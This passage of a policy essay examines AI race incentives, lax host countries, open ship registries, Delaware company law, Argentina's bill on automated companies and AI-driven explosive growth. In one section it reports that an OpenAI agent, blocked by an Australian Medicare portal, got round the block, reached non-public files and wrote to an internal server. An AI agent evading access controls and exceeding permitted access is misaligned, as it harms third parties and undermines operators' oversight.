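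*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) distinguishes two reasons why developers go too fast. They want to win, and each bears only part of the danger it creates, much as a host country does. In the paper's main scenario, three racing developers take 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering for machine learning to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent. If they followed a common rule that served their joint interests, they would take 69 months and the probability would fall to about 4 percent.

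Gan attributes about 65 percent of the difference in risk to the wish to win and the rest to the shared danger. In a milder scenario, where the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, the shared danger accounts for more than half. These figures are illustrative because he takes the 18 months and the 75 percent from another group's scenario and fits the model to them.

### When governments are the players

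In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a disaster is equally bad for every team, and the danger comes from each team's desire to beat the others. If the teams felt no enmity toward each other, they would all choose complete safety. A host country that would bear only a small share of the harm, however, might accept danger even if it had no rivals.

A small host usually isn't trying to build the first powerful AI, so it has little reason to care who does. But it also bears very little of the expected harm. The United States and China would bear much more, yet their rivalry may lead them to accept as much danger as a small country would. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

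*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two rival governments. A government that restrains only its own developers remains exposed to the other country's progress, and its restraint can raise the worldwide risk. Both governments gain if they slow down together, but each is tempted to advance in secret.

Governments set safety rules, but developers choose where to work and how careful to be. A new host with loose rules can therefore make the race more dangerous without adding another team, by letting an existing team take fewer precautions.

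Hosts can also affect safety through subsidies. Jensen and colleagues note that countries may regulate too little in order to outcompete their rivals. In their model, developers buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. A very large subsidy to one developer makes the race safer, because the others can no longer compete, which leaves the leader free to be careful. A smaller subsidy can make the race more dangerous. If safety gets much harder as performance improves, helping a weaker developer catch up encourages both to neglect safety.

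A host could raise the risk without loosening any rules. A small state that gives a lagging developer cheap electricity may help it catch up with the leader. The state would have to know a lot about the race between developers to tell whether its subsidy raised or lowered the risk.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind their opponent were more likely to choose unsafe development. They also responded to the opponent's earlier behaviour. A cabinet with advisers may behave differently from a person in an experiment, but a government that believes its country is missing out on AI could face a similar temptation.

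*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) treats regulators as players with interests of their own. In its basic model, a regulator gets the same funding whether or not it enforces the rules, and enforcement costs money, so the regulator always does better by not enforcing them, however heavily the law punishes unsafe developers. Enforcement can become the better choice if the government rewards regulators for catching unsafe developers, or if users refuse to use AI when its regulator has a bad reputation. The model doesn't cover regulators in competing countries, but the temptation not to enforce the rules would probably be stronger there, since a strict regulator might also lose the developer to another country.

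### Why countries may not agree on common rules

Common rules would remove the advantage of being lax, but Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2025) explain in *AI regulation* why they don't expect the world to adopt such rules. They describe regulation as a game in which a government first regulates activity on its own territory. Companies then comply, leave the market, or move the regulated activity abroad while still trying to serve customers in that country. The government can tolerate the move or extend its law to what companies do abroad.

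A company can make a product in one country and offer it in others, as Google did with Google Books. Google scanned the books in the United States, where it could defend the copying as fair use. Because the scanning took place outside Europe, Google avoided copyright liability there while still offering the service to Europeans. AI developers can separate training from use in the same way, so a small country can matter as a host even if it has hardly any users of its own.

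A company that saves money because of a country's policies can also share some of the savings with that country. Lancieri and colleagues give the example of Ireland, where technology companies brought well-paid jobs and exports. This encouraged Ireland to lower taxes and regulatory requirements further while other EU countries bore the costs, and Luxembourg and the Netherlands matched its incentives. Shared savings raise B in the decision rule. If looser rules save a developer $10 billion and it passes $1 billion to the host, B in the example rises from $5 billion to $6 billion.

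Countries tend to agree on common rules when their preferences are fairly similar and different rules would be expensive for companies. Different AI rules would be expensive because developers save a great deal by selling the same model everywhere. But Lancieri and colleagues think governments now care so much about national security and leading in AI that they will put up with the cost. Some may even accept worse models at home if this leaves them ahead of their rivals.

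They also doubt that everyone will end up following one strict regulator, a pattern called the Brussels effect. Apple switched its new iPhones to USB-C chargers worldwide after the EU required them in Europe, but no other government cared much about keeping the old connector, whereas many care about AI rules. Companies can also keep a product out of a strict market. Apple and Meta have both held back AI models from Europe, citing its unpredictable rules.

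The EU's AI Act covers foreign developers whose systems affect the European market, so developers cannot fully avoid it by moving their computers abroad. But it is unclear whether EU copyright law applies to training outside the EU, and this uncertainty gives companies a reason to train elsewhere.

Lancieri and colleagues therefore expect fragmented rules with occasional cooperation, mostly among allies. In a summary of their work for the website ProMarket, they cite the American executive order of January 2025, which removed several safety and transparency requirements, as a step in this direction. The order also shows that a country that would bear a large share of the harm from AI won't necessarily be cautious.

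Their forecast rests on past cases rather than a statistical test, and they say it could change if governments came to agree that AI threatens humanity. Separate national rules can work well for harms that stay inside each country, but they work badly for a risk to everyone, because one country with loose rules may be enough to cause the disaster.

### Harm at home and harm abroad

A small country's share of the harm can be much larger than its share of the world's population. Water shortages and higher electricity prices fall mainly on the host, and an enemy may attack the site. If the host in the example bore 3 percent of the expected harm instead of 0.1 percent, it would expect to lose $6 billion and would refuse.

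But protecting people near the site doesn't necessarily protect anyone else. A government can require a developer to recycle its cooling water and pay for its own power lines without making the model any less dangerous. The AI itself can also cause harm far from its developer, as Australia found in 2026.

On 18 June an OpenAI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, was researching public spending on medicine and tried to get information from a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. When the site blocked its requests, the agent found a way around the restrictions, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. It reached non-public files and wrote files onto an internal server, as Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal* reports. OpenAI said this happened during an internal evaluation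 and that its models "took actions we did not intend".

OpenAI said it learned of the incident in August, during a wider review of its agents' behaviour, but didn't notify the Australian government until 10 September, 12 weeks after the breach. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the incident public later that month and told OpenAI's chief executive of Australia's "extreme concern". Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the investigation will also examine why government systems failed to detect the breach.

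The damage appears to have been small. OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had accessed patient records, and said it had seen only aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor".

OpenAI is an American company, so the incident isn't evidence about small hosts, but it shows that some kinds of harm can fall almost entirely outside a large host country. Australia bore nearly all the harm in this case, though it had no say in how OpenAI ran the evaluation. Size makes a country more cautious only when a disaster would also hurt many of its own people.

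### Reputation, liability and clear rules

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, name market pressure, liability and regulation as the main reasons for companies to be careful. They expect all three to be weaker for AI than for most products, partly because customers can't easily judge how safe a system is and because some of the harm falls on people who never bought it.

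Host countries could face similar pressure. Other governments might demand compensation or impose sanctions after an accident, and investors might leave. This would raise the host's expected loss, but a small country's wealth limits how much it can lose. Suppose it produces $30 billion a year and other countries could take a year's output after a disaster. Because hosting raises the probability of disaster by only 0.2 percentage points, the expected cost is $60 million, far below the $5 billion benefit.

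A good reputation can also be worth money before anything goes wrong. In Alalawi and colleagues' model, careful regulation can be profitable when users avoid AI whose regulator has a bad reputation. But this would discipline a host country only if users knew where the developer had trained its AI, and few chatbot users do. Banks and governments that buy AI services are better placed to ask.

Some developers may also prefer clear rules to weak ones. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and that investment flows towards regulated markets. Much of the research behind this argument is about environmental regulation, and one review Abiri cites found that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness.

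Apple's and Meta's complaints about Europe partly fit this view, since both companies objected to unpredictable rules. But clear rules can be strict or loose, and a developer might prefer rules that are both clear and loose. A small state that can connect a site to the grid sooner than its rivals has less need to offer loose rules, and could require safety tests and still win the project.

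## Ship registries, company law and Argentina's bill on AI-run companies

A state can earn money by giving ships or companies a legal home, even if they operate almost entirely elsewhere. It needs a registry, suitable laws and courts that owners trust, but hardly any land or electricity. Panama and Liberia have done this with ships for decades, and the American state of Delaware has done it with companies. Argentina's government now wants to do it with companies run by AI agents.

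### Open ship registries

Every ship has a nationality, and the country whose flag it flies is responsible for its safety rules and working conditions. Many countries register only ships that their own citizens or companies own, but an open registry takes ships from almost any owner. Two American passenger liners moved to Panama's registry in 1922 so that they could serve alcohol during Prohibition. Liberia opened its registry in 1948 with the help of Edward Stettinius, a former US secretary of state, and the Marshall Islands, a Pacific country of about 40,000 people, followed around 1990. According to UNCTAD, at the start of 2025 ships flying Liberia's flag made up about 17 percent of the world's shipping capacity, Panama's about 15 percent and the Marshall Islands' about 13 percent.

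A shipowner who uses an open registry usually pays fees based on the ship's size instead of a tax on its profits. The owner can also hire sailors from any country at that country's usual wages, and can often stay anonymous by owning the ship through a company.

The state earns a little from each of many ships. BBC News reported in 2014 that Panama's registry brought in about half a billion dollars a year in fees, services and taxes, or about $60,000 per ship. Private firms in Virginia run the registries of Liberia and the Marshall Islands, so some of the skilled work is done in the United States. The income doesn't always help the population. In 2001 a UN panel found that money from Liberia's registry had paid for arms shipments that broke UN sanctions.

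A badly run ship can do harm far from its flag state. The Liberian-flagged tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall in 1967, and the *Amoco Cadiz*, also Liberian-flagged, spilled about 220,000 tonnes of oil on the coast of Brittany in 1978. Two wrecks are not enough to show that open registries are more dangerous, since those registries also have more ships. Alderton and Winchester (2002), in *Flag states and safety*, found large differences in accident rates among the open registries themselves. Registering foreign ships therefore need not make a fleet unsafe, but it lets careless owners look for a lax registry.

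### How ports raised standards

France and Britain could not change Liberia's rules, but they could inspect Liberian ships in their own ports. In 1982, after the *Amoco Cadiz* disaster, 14 European countries agreed in the Paris Memorandum to inspect foreign ships systematically and share the results. Membership has since roughly doubled, and other regions have similar agreements.

An inspector checks a ship's certificates, equipment and crew against international safety conventions. If the defects are serious, the port detains the ship until the owner repairs them, and the detention can cost far more in lost business than the repair. Ships from countries that never signed a convention have to meet the same standard, so staying out gives a registry's customers no advantage.

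The Paris group also puts each flag on a white, grey or black list according to how often inspectors have detained its ships over three years. High-risk ships face inspection every five or six months, while low-risk ones may go two or three years between inspections. A ship under a grey-listed or black-listed flag can be banned from the region's ports if it is detained repeatedly. One owner's neglect can therefore lead to stricter treatment of every other ship under the same flag, which gives the registry a commercial reason to turn bad ships away.

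Detentions fell from more than 9 percent of inspections in 2000 to about 3 percent in the late 2010s. Safer ship designs and newer fleets probably explain part of the fall. *On the effectiveness of port state control inspections* (Cariou, Mejia and Wolff, 2008) used Swedish records to follow individual ships and estimated that an inspection reduced the defects found at the next one by 63 percent. Liberia and the Marshall Islands are now on the Paris white list, while Panama dropped from the white list to the grey list in 2023. In *Flagging Standards* (2006), DeSombre concludes that competition among registries led to standards between the strictest and the loosest, because ports and buyers of shipping could shut out the worst ships.

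This only works on ships that need those ports. Since 2022, hundreds of older tankers carrying Russian oil have avoided Western ports and insurers. Many have moved to small registries such as Gabon's or sailed under false flags.

Inspections also don't compensate victims. Shipowners often put each ship in a separate company, so that people harmed by one ship can't claim the value of the others. The *Torrey Canyon* belonged to a company with few assets besides its tankers. Britain had to wait until a sister ship called at Singapore to have it arrested, and the owners later paid Britain and France £3 million. A 1969 convention made tanker owners liable for oil pollution without proof of fault and required them to carry insurance. Countries in the convention must demand proof of insurance from every large tanker that enters their ports, whatever its flag.

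### Delaware and the dispute over company law

An American company can incorporate in any state, even one where it has no offices. That state's law then governs relations among the company's shareholders, directors and managers wherever the company operates. Other states' laws still protect people outside the company, so a Delaware company with a factory in Ohio must follow Ohio's pollution rules.

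Delaware has about a million people and is the legal home of about two thirds of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. Taxes and fees on companies bring it roughly $2 billion a year, close to a third of its general revenue and about $1,900 per resident. New Jersey used to lead in registering companies, but in 1913 its governor, Woodrow Wilson, tightened the state's company law, and many companies moved to Delaware. New Jersey soon repealed most of the changes but never regained its lead.

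William Cary, a former head of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, called this a race to the bottom in *Federalism and Corporate Law* (1974). He argued that managers decide where a company incorporates, so a state that wants incorporation fees will write laws that favour managers over shareholders. He wanted Congress to set minimum standards for large companies.

Ralph Winter, a Yale law professor, replied in *State Law, Shareholder Protection, and the Theory of the Corporation* (1977) that bad law would hurt managers too. If Delaware let managers cheat shareholders, investors would pay less for Delaware shares. Companies there would find it harder to raise money, and low share prices would attract buyers who might replace the managers. Managers would therefore choose laws that shareholders valued, and competition among states would improve the law.

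Studies of share prices have not settled the dispute. Daines (2001), in *Does Delaware Law Improve Firm Value?*, found that Delaware companies were worth about 5 percent more than similar companies elsewhere between 1981 and 1996. But Subramanian (2004), in *The Disappearing Delaware Effect*, found the advantage only among small companies and only until 1996. Companies that choose Delaware may also differ from others in ways that affect their value.

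Other scholars doubt that the states compete much. In *The Myth of State Competition in Corporate Law* (2002), Kahan and Kamar point out that most states would earn very little from attracting more incorporations, and that few had tried to build courts like Delaware's. In *Firms' Decisions Where to Incorporate* (2003), Bebchuk and Cohen found that companies that don't choose Delaware mostly incorporate in their home state. Mark Roe argues that Delaware's main rival is the federal government, which could replace state law if Delaware went too far.

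Competition has since become more visible. In January 2024 a Delaware judge cancelled Elon Musk's Tesla pay package, worth about $56 billion, and that June Tesla's shareholders voted to move its legal home to Texas. Delaware's Supreme Court restored the package in December 2025. Texas now lets listed companies require shareholders to own up to 3 percent of the shares before they can sue directors on the company's behalf. At a company worth $1 trillion, 3 percent is $30 billion of shares. In Nevada, directors are usually personally liable only for intentional misconduct, fraud or knowingly breaking the law. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz moved its legal home there in 2025.

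In March 2025 Delaware made it easier for controlling shareholders to do business with their own companies and harder for other shareholders to obtain internal records. The change looks like a direct response to the departures, and it favours the people who decide where a company incorporates, as Cary predicted. Evidence from Nevada also gives his view some support. Barzuza and Smith (2014), in *What Happens in Nevada?*, found that companies incorporated there were 30 to 40 percent more likely to have to correct their published accounts, though Nevada's law may attract badly managed companies more than it causes bad management. Most large companies have stayed in Delaware.

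A state can also use its company law to demand more of the companies incorporated there. OpenAI has its offices in California but is incorporated in Delaware. When it restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of both states secured commitments on safety oversight before allowing the plan. Delaware's attorney general had this influence even though none of OpenAI's large data centres were in the state. A government that depended on one developer for its income might have been afraid to use such influence.

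### What Argentina is offering

In June 2026 President Javier Milei and his deregulation minister, Federico Sturzenegger, promised AI companies in the Financial Times that Argentina would leave AI unregulated, create a legal form for "non-human corporations" and keep taxes competitive. Ámbito's *Javier Milei impulsa proyecto para crear empresas sin trabajadores* quotes their comparison with the Dutch East India Company, founded in 1602, which they credit with introducing the limited liability company. They argue that the Industrial Revolution needed limited liability companies as much as it needed machines.

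Milei wants to cut the corporate tax rate from 25 to 15 percent for projects that invest at least $1 billion in AI or other favoured industries, according to UA.News' *President Milei proposes cutting tax on AI projects to 15%*, which summarises a report in Der Spiegel. Large Argentine companies ordinarily pay 35 percent, so the 25 percent appears to be the rate that large investors already get under a 2024 scheme called RIGI. A project with a taxable profit of $200 million a year would pay $30 million in tax instead of $50 million.

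The tax cut and the new company form would mostly help different businesses because of the investment threshold. An AI agent that sells translations or software needs far less than $1 billion of equipment. Argentina taxes companies registered there on their worldwide profits, so a small AI-run company would pay an ordinary rate of 25 to 35 percent. A shipowner in Panama pays no profit tax on international voyages. Argentina therefore has less to offer a small AI-run company than Panama offers a shipowner.

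The promise not to regulate AI may not outlast the government that makes it. Milei's term ends in December 2027, and a later Congress could pass an AI law. RIGI guarantees investors stable tax treatment for 30 years, but they may doubt that guarantee because Argentina has faced more claims than almost any other country at ICSID, the arbitration centre that is hearing the Próspera case.

### What the draft law says

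In remarks quoted by the news outlet CNA, Milei described companies without human employees, in which AI agents or robots "exercise independent judgment in unpredictable environments". The government's draft law of 28 May 2026, Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Ley General de Sociedades* (2026), is more cautious. It would replace Argentina's 1972 company law, and only a few of its 277 articles concern AI.

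Article 14 defines an "automated company" as one that carries out its business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees for its ordinary operations. Any type of company in the law can qualify if it declares in its statutes that it is automated and puts "Automatizada" in its name. The company is the legal person, and the AI system gets no rights of its own.

The company still needs at least one administrator, either a human or another company, which must appoint a human to do the job. Article 102 lets administrators use AI to make decisions, but they remain responsible for setting up the system and for supervising it and its results. A human must therefore be legally in charge, though the draft doesn't specify how closely that person must supervise the system. One person could probably administer hundreds of automated companies and barely look at any of them.

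If an AI agent harms someone, the company pays with its own assets. The owners normally lose only what they agreed to invest, and the general rules let them set the share capital at any amount. Under Article 101, the administrators are liable only if they were at fault. A court can disregard the company and hold its owners liable if they used it to break the law or frustrate other people's rights, even without proof that they meant to. But under the draft, courts should do this sparingly.

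The draft also creates a legal form for decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), whose members hold digital tokens and whose rules run partly as software, often on a blockchain. A DAO would need at least one human legal representative and would have to know who holds its tokens. Stanciuc's article for the technology site The Next Web, *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026), also mentions a human founder, called the promoter, with unlimited liability. This liability would cover only the obligations of setting up the DAO and would end once the DAO is registered, so it would protect outsiders less than "unlimited" suggests. After registration, victims could claim against the DAO's assets, or against the representative for intentional harm, abuse of powers or breaking the law, the statutes or instructions.

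Supervisors could ask a DAO for information, but they would need a court order to examine any part of its software protected as intellectual property or a trade secret. In an AI-run company, the protected software could be what an investigator most needs to see.

### Whether legal personhood makes AI companies accountable

The historian Yuval Noah Harari replied to Milei that legal personhood would be a "master key" to the financial, economic and political system. He added that nobody can send an AI to prison. The Buenos Aires Herald's *Milei, Harari clash over ‘non-human companies’ as Argentina pushes AI legal framework* reports Harari's concern that AI-run companies could escape human oversight.

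Milei answered in an official statement, Presidencia de la Nación's *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026). He argues that a company has its own assets, which someone cheated by an AI could claim against. He thinks legal personhood is more necessary if AI-run companies are riskier than others. He adds that bankruptcy would be a kind of death for an AI, which would probably make it more careful than a human executive. He blames the Dutch East India Company's abuses on the powers the state gave it, such as the right to use military force.

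The argument about assets holds only if the company has enough of them to pay for the harm it might cause. Suppose an AI-run company makes a profit of $100,000 a year, owns $200,000 of assets and has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $50 million of harm. The expected harm is $500,000 a year, five times the profit. But the company can lose at most $200,000, so its expected loss is only $2,000 a year and its owner has good reason to continue. If the law required insurance for the full $50 million, the premium would be at least $500,000 a year, and the owner would have to make the agent safer or close the company.

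The bankruptcy argument is weaker because it depends on the AI wanting its particular company to survive. An agent could instead be indifferent or expect to continue its work in another company. The draft requires registries to register one common type of company within 24 hours, so an owner could quickly replace a bankrupt company.

The bill draws on an academic proposal by Emiliano Kargieman, who heads the satellite company Satellogic. His version included supervisory bodies, insurance, a jointly liable human committee and an off switch. The bill specifies none of these, according to *Milei y su plan de crear un “laboratorio de impunidad artificial”*, a report by the news agency EFE in El Mostrador. Oscar Soria of the think tank The Common Initiative called the plan a "laboratory of artificial impunity". Pablo Serdán, a lawyer who works on AI, told EFE that even with a named human it would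 be hard to prove fault when an algorithm made the decision.

Supporters reply that the change is smaller than both Milei and his critics suggest. Diego Duprat, a law professor who helped write the bill, told CNA that automated companies already exist in some forms, such as supermarkets without cashiers. American scholars have discussed for a decade how someone might put an algorithm in control of an ordinary limited liability company. LoPucki (2018) argued in *Algorithmic Entities* that competition among governments for company registrations would make this hard to prevent. Wyoming has recognised DAOs by law since 2021, and the Marshall Islands since 2022. An Argentine automated company would at least have to warn customers in its name, unlike an ordinary company that quietly uses AI.

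María Gisele Cano, a corporate lawyer, told CNA that a clear legal framework could attract investors and that more than a dozen entrepreneurs had asked her about the proposal. Yonathan Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama, thinks Argentina could gain a "huge competitive advantage", but suggests giving AI agents a digital ID for their dealings with people and companies. Ricardo Mihura Estrada, a former president of Bitcoin Argentina, doubts that people used to anonymity will accept a DAO that must identify its members.

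### The bill in Congress

Sturzenegger defended the bill before the Senate's general legislation committee in June 2026. Muñoz (2026), in *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*, reports concerns about liability, state control, money laundering and jobs. The committee then paused its debate and resumed it on 11 August, according to Ybarra (2026), in *Senado*.

Later that month Patricia Bullrich, who leads the government's senators, announced an amendment to require a responsible person in every automated company. The company's management would have to include at least a legal person able to control the automated systems, according to El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026). This would rule out a company with no human involvement. It adds little to the May draft, which already required a human or a company with a human appointee. But researchers at the University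 of Buenos Aires read the text sent to the Senate as allowing boards made up of AI agents, according to iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial*. Either that text differed from the draft, or the researchers interpreted the article on AI decisions more broadly. The amendment would at least settle whether such boards are allowed.

The bill was still in committee in late September. A separate proposal in the lower house (Cámara de Diputados), the *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*, would also allow automated companies. It lists human responsibility and safeguards for outsiders among its subjects.

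The government has introduced some of its other company reforms without Congress. A resolution by the company regulator in Buenos Aires lets a company use an electronic address as its legal seat, combine unrelated businesses and accept crypto assets as capital, according to Ámbito's *El Gobierno avanzó con varias de las modificaciones que propuso en junio* (2026). These changes would make an AI-run company easier to set up, but they don't create the automated company.

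### What investment has followed

As of July 2026, no companies or investment commitments were connected to the bill, a representative of the presidential spokesperson's office told CNA. This is unsurprising because Congress hasn't passed the bill, and registering companies wouldn't necessarily bring large investments anyway.

Argentina's largest data centre plan, a project of up to $25 billion that OpenAI and the energy company Sur Energy announced in October 2025, is older than the bill. UA.News reports that no new information about it has emerged. The Polish company Green Capital plans a $3 billion data centre in Patagonia that large technology companies could rent. Representatives of OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Oracle have visited Buenos Aires, and the data centre developer Crusoe sought talks with energy officials, but none of this commits anyone to build.

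Argentina has about 40 MW of data centre capacity, compared with about 400 MW in Chile. Patagonia offers a cool climate, strong winds and nearby shale gas, but investors in the region have more often chosen Uruguay, Mexico or Brazil. Environmental activists and representatives of the Mapuche, an Indigenous people, have raised concerns about the plans. Alan Rocha Varsanyi, a researcher at the environmental group Observatorio Petrolero Sur, warns that Argentina could end up exporting the computing capacity to wherever companies such as OpenAI need it.

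Lan Xuezhao, a venture capitalist who invests in AI start-ups, told CNA that founders worry most about computing power, chips and energy. She said light regulation could become more attractive as American and European rules tighten, but the bill probably won't make Argentina an AI hub unless skilled people move there. Her answer concerns people who build AI businesses, and someone who only wants a legal home for an AI agent wouldn't have to move.

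### Whether an AI-run company is more like a ship or a Delaware company

Suppose an automated company is registered in Buenos Aires, rents servers in Virginia and sells services to people in Brazil. Argentina would supply little more than the legal form, as Delaware does. Brazilian consumer law would still apply to what the company does in Brazil, and American law would apply to the servers, so Argentina's promise not to regulate AI would free the company from less regulation than it suggests.

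But the dispute over Delaware is mostly about harm to shareholders, and Winter's argument depends on the fact that they choose to invest and can pay less for shares under bad law. A stranger whose bank account an AI agent empties never chose to invest, and a low share price wouldn't protect that person. Like a badly run tanker, an AI-run company can harm people in other countries. Argentina would collect the fees and bear only part of the harm, which gives it the same reason to accept risk as a small country that hosts a dangerous project.

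| | Ship in an open registry | Delaware company | AI-run company abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main victims of weak rules | Crews and foreign coasts | Shareholders | Users and strangers |
| What protects them | Port inspection and insurance | Share prices, courts and the threat of federal law | Law where the users live, if anyone can enforce it |
| What a victim can seize | The ship or a sister ship | The company's assets | Possibly a small bank account |

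A ship is also valuable and has to enter a port sooner or later, where officials can detain it until the owner pays or repairs it. An AI service can reach Brazil over a network, leaving Brazil nothing to detain, and its operator can register a new company if the old one fails. Governments could still act against the cloud providers, banks and app stores that the service depends on, which might give them some of the control that ports give them over ships. So AI-run companies that sell abroad are most like ships in an open registry, except that they are harder for other countries to inspect.

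The ship comparison doesn't fit every automated company. A robot factory in Patagonia would have buildings and machines that Argentine courts could seize, and its accidents would mostly hurt people in Argentina, so the government would have a stronger reason of its own to demand safe operation. For companies that work only online, the most useful precedent may be the insurance rule for tankers. Other countries could bar an automated company from doing business with their banks unless it proved that it was insured, whatever Argentine law required.

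## What a small host could gain if AI speeds up growth

A data centre today brings its host some tax and a few permanent jobs, and a company registry brings in fees. Hosting would be worth far more if AI could run factories, mines and building sites with hardly any human workers, because a country's output would no longer depend on how many people live there. Some researchers think this could make a small country's income many times larger.

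### Shulman's argument

The researcher Carl Shulman made this case in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost.

A country that keeps building factories today soon runs out of people to work in them. Shulman argues that if AI can do any job a person can, including steering robots, industry can produce its own workers, and output can keep doubling until energy, land or minerals run short. He estimates the pace from how quickly the machines would pay for themselves. In 2024 an advanced AI chip cost about $30,000, which a professional on $100 an hour earns in 300 hours. An industrial robot costs $50,000 to $100,000 and could replace several factory workers if its software were good enough. The best solar panels generate the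 energy used to make them in less than a year. He concludes that the whole system could double in under a year, and eventually perhaps in a few months.

He then considers countries that restrict construction. Rich countries often do, and in New York and San Francisco legal limits have pushed housing prices to several times the cost of building. A country that restricted robot factories and power plants in the same way would give up an enormous income.

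Shulman thinks that if the United States held back, some other country would allow the construction. His example is the UAE, which built up Dubai and Abu Dhabi by offering companies a favourable environment. He thinks the UAE would go ahead if it could multiply its income a hundredfold by becoming a regulatory haven, though the hundredfold figure is an illustration and isn't derived from anything about the UAE. He expects the haven's success to put pressure on restrictive countries to change their own rules.

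Any permissive country could try this, but a small one would need far less industry to make its people rich. The UAE produces roughly half a trillion dollars a year, so a hundredfold increase would raise its annual output to about $50 trillion, a little under half of what the world produces now. The same increase in the United States would mean producing about $3,000 trillion a year.

### How long it would take to overtake the world

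Suppose a small economy produces $0.5 trillion a year and doubles every year, while the rest of the world produces $110 trillion and grows by 3 percent. The rest of the world starts out 220 times larger, which is nearly eight doublings. If *d* is the small economy's doubling time in years, it draws level after

years = 7.78 / (1/d − 0.043)

If *d* is one, this takes just over eight years, and each side then produces about $140 trillion. The table shows results for different doubling times.

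| Doubling time | Growth per year | Years to grow a hundredfold | Years to overtake the rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 300% | 3 | 4 |
| 1 year | 100% | 7 | 8 |
| 20 months | 52% | 11 | 14 |
| 2 years | 41% | 13 | 17 |
| 2.6 years | 30% | 18 | 23 |
| 7.3 years | 10% | 48 | 82 |

The last row is roughly the pace China sustained during its boom, so an economy growing only that fast would need most of a century.

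The result is very different if other countries copy the small one. Suppose their economies also start doubling every year, three years after the small one does. By then the small economy has reached $4 trillion and the rest of the world about $120 trillion. Both then grow at the same pace, so the small economy stays at about 3 percent of the total. It would need an eight-year head start to catch up with the rest of the world, and other countries probably wouldn't wait that long. Its people would still be far richer than before, so a small state could have good reason to host robot industry even if it never overtook other economies.

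The example also holds only if the small economy can get everything it needs. After eight years, its use of chips, machine tools, minerals and energy would be more than 250 times today's, unless it learned to use less of them per unit of output. It would also need customers abroad for whatever it didn't consume or reinvest.

Growth on this scale could require a great deal of electricity. The UAE generates roughly 18 GW on average, so a hundredfold increase would be 1,800 GW, about half of what the whole world generates. Solar panels in the Gulf yield around 50 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night, so they would have to cover more than 40 percent of the country to supply that much. Nuclear plants would take up less space, and income can also grow through better goods that need no more power. But a small country could reach its physical limits at about the point where Shulman's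 illustration ends.

### Whether industry could grow that fast

The most detailed estimate of the pace comes from *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving. Binder used US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what equipment it owns. In his model, robots and chips replace the workers, and the economy could double in about a year without any new technology if it reinvested everything it produced. If half the output went to people instead, doubling would take 20 months, and an economy that gave up fossil fuels would need closer to two years.

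Binder expects growth to start more slowly than this pace, because few robots exist and the machine tools needed to build more are scarce. He thinks total production would take several years to double, and electricity generation about four years.

His calculation fits the United States much better than a small state, because it describes an economy that contains all 402 industries. The UAE has never had chip factories to copy, so it would have to import most of its first machines, which foreign investors might gladly pay for. The world invests about a quarter of its output, and 1 percent of that investment would be almost $0.3 trillion a year, more than half of what the small economy in the example produces. This kind of growth could be very fast, but only as long as foreign investors and suppliers cooperated.

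Binder also measures physical output and does not convert it into income. He expects goods to become extremely cheap once machines make everything. If the UAE produced a hundred times as much but the price of its exports fell by 90 percent relative to its imports, its output could buy only ten times as much abroad.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, examined the arguments for and against explosive growth, which they define as world output rising by at least 30 percent a year. That is less than a third of the rate in the one-year example. They put the odds of explosive growth by the end of this century at about even.

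Erdil and Besiroglu base their case for explosive growth on standard growth models, most of which predict it once AI can substitute for workers. One of these models predicts it even without new ideas. They estimated that the computing needed to match one worker would cost about $15,000, and that at that price an economy that invested at least 20 percent of its output could grow by more than 30 percent a year. But they based the amount of computing on a rough estimate of how much a human brain does. If the true amount is ten times higher, explosive growth looks unlikely at 2023 chip prices, although chip prices have tended to halve about every two and a half years.

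The case against it is partly about the tasks that AI can't do. If AI makes every task very cheap except for a fraction *f*, and the workers it frees move to the remaining ones, output rises by a factor of

f^((1 − ρ)/ρ)

where ρ is a negative number that measures how badly a shortage of one task holds back the others. If AI can't do 10 percent of tasks and ρ is −1, output rises a hundredfold. If it can't do 25 percent and ρ is −2, output rises only eightfold. Spread over 20 years, that is the difference between growth of 26 percent a year and 11 percent. A small country would run short of people for these tasks sooner than a large one, but it could recruit them abroad, as the UAE does already. Nearly nine in ten of its residents are foreigners.

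Erdil and Besiroglu also consider regulation, shortages of land and energy, slow automation and AI that is too unreliable to work unsupervised. They think each is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, but they don't rule any out. Shulman thought in 2024 that a transition like the one he describes would more likely than not begin within 20 years. Erdil and Besiroglu report that in 2021 Tom Davidson put the probability of explosive growth this century at 30 percent, conditional on sufficiently advanced AI arriving.

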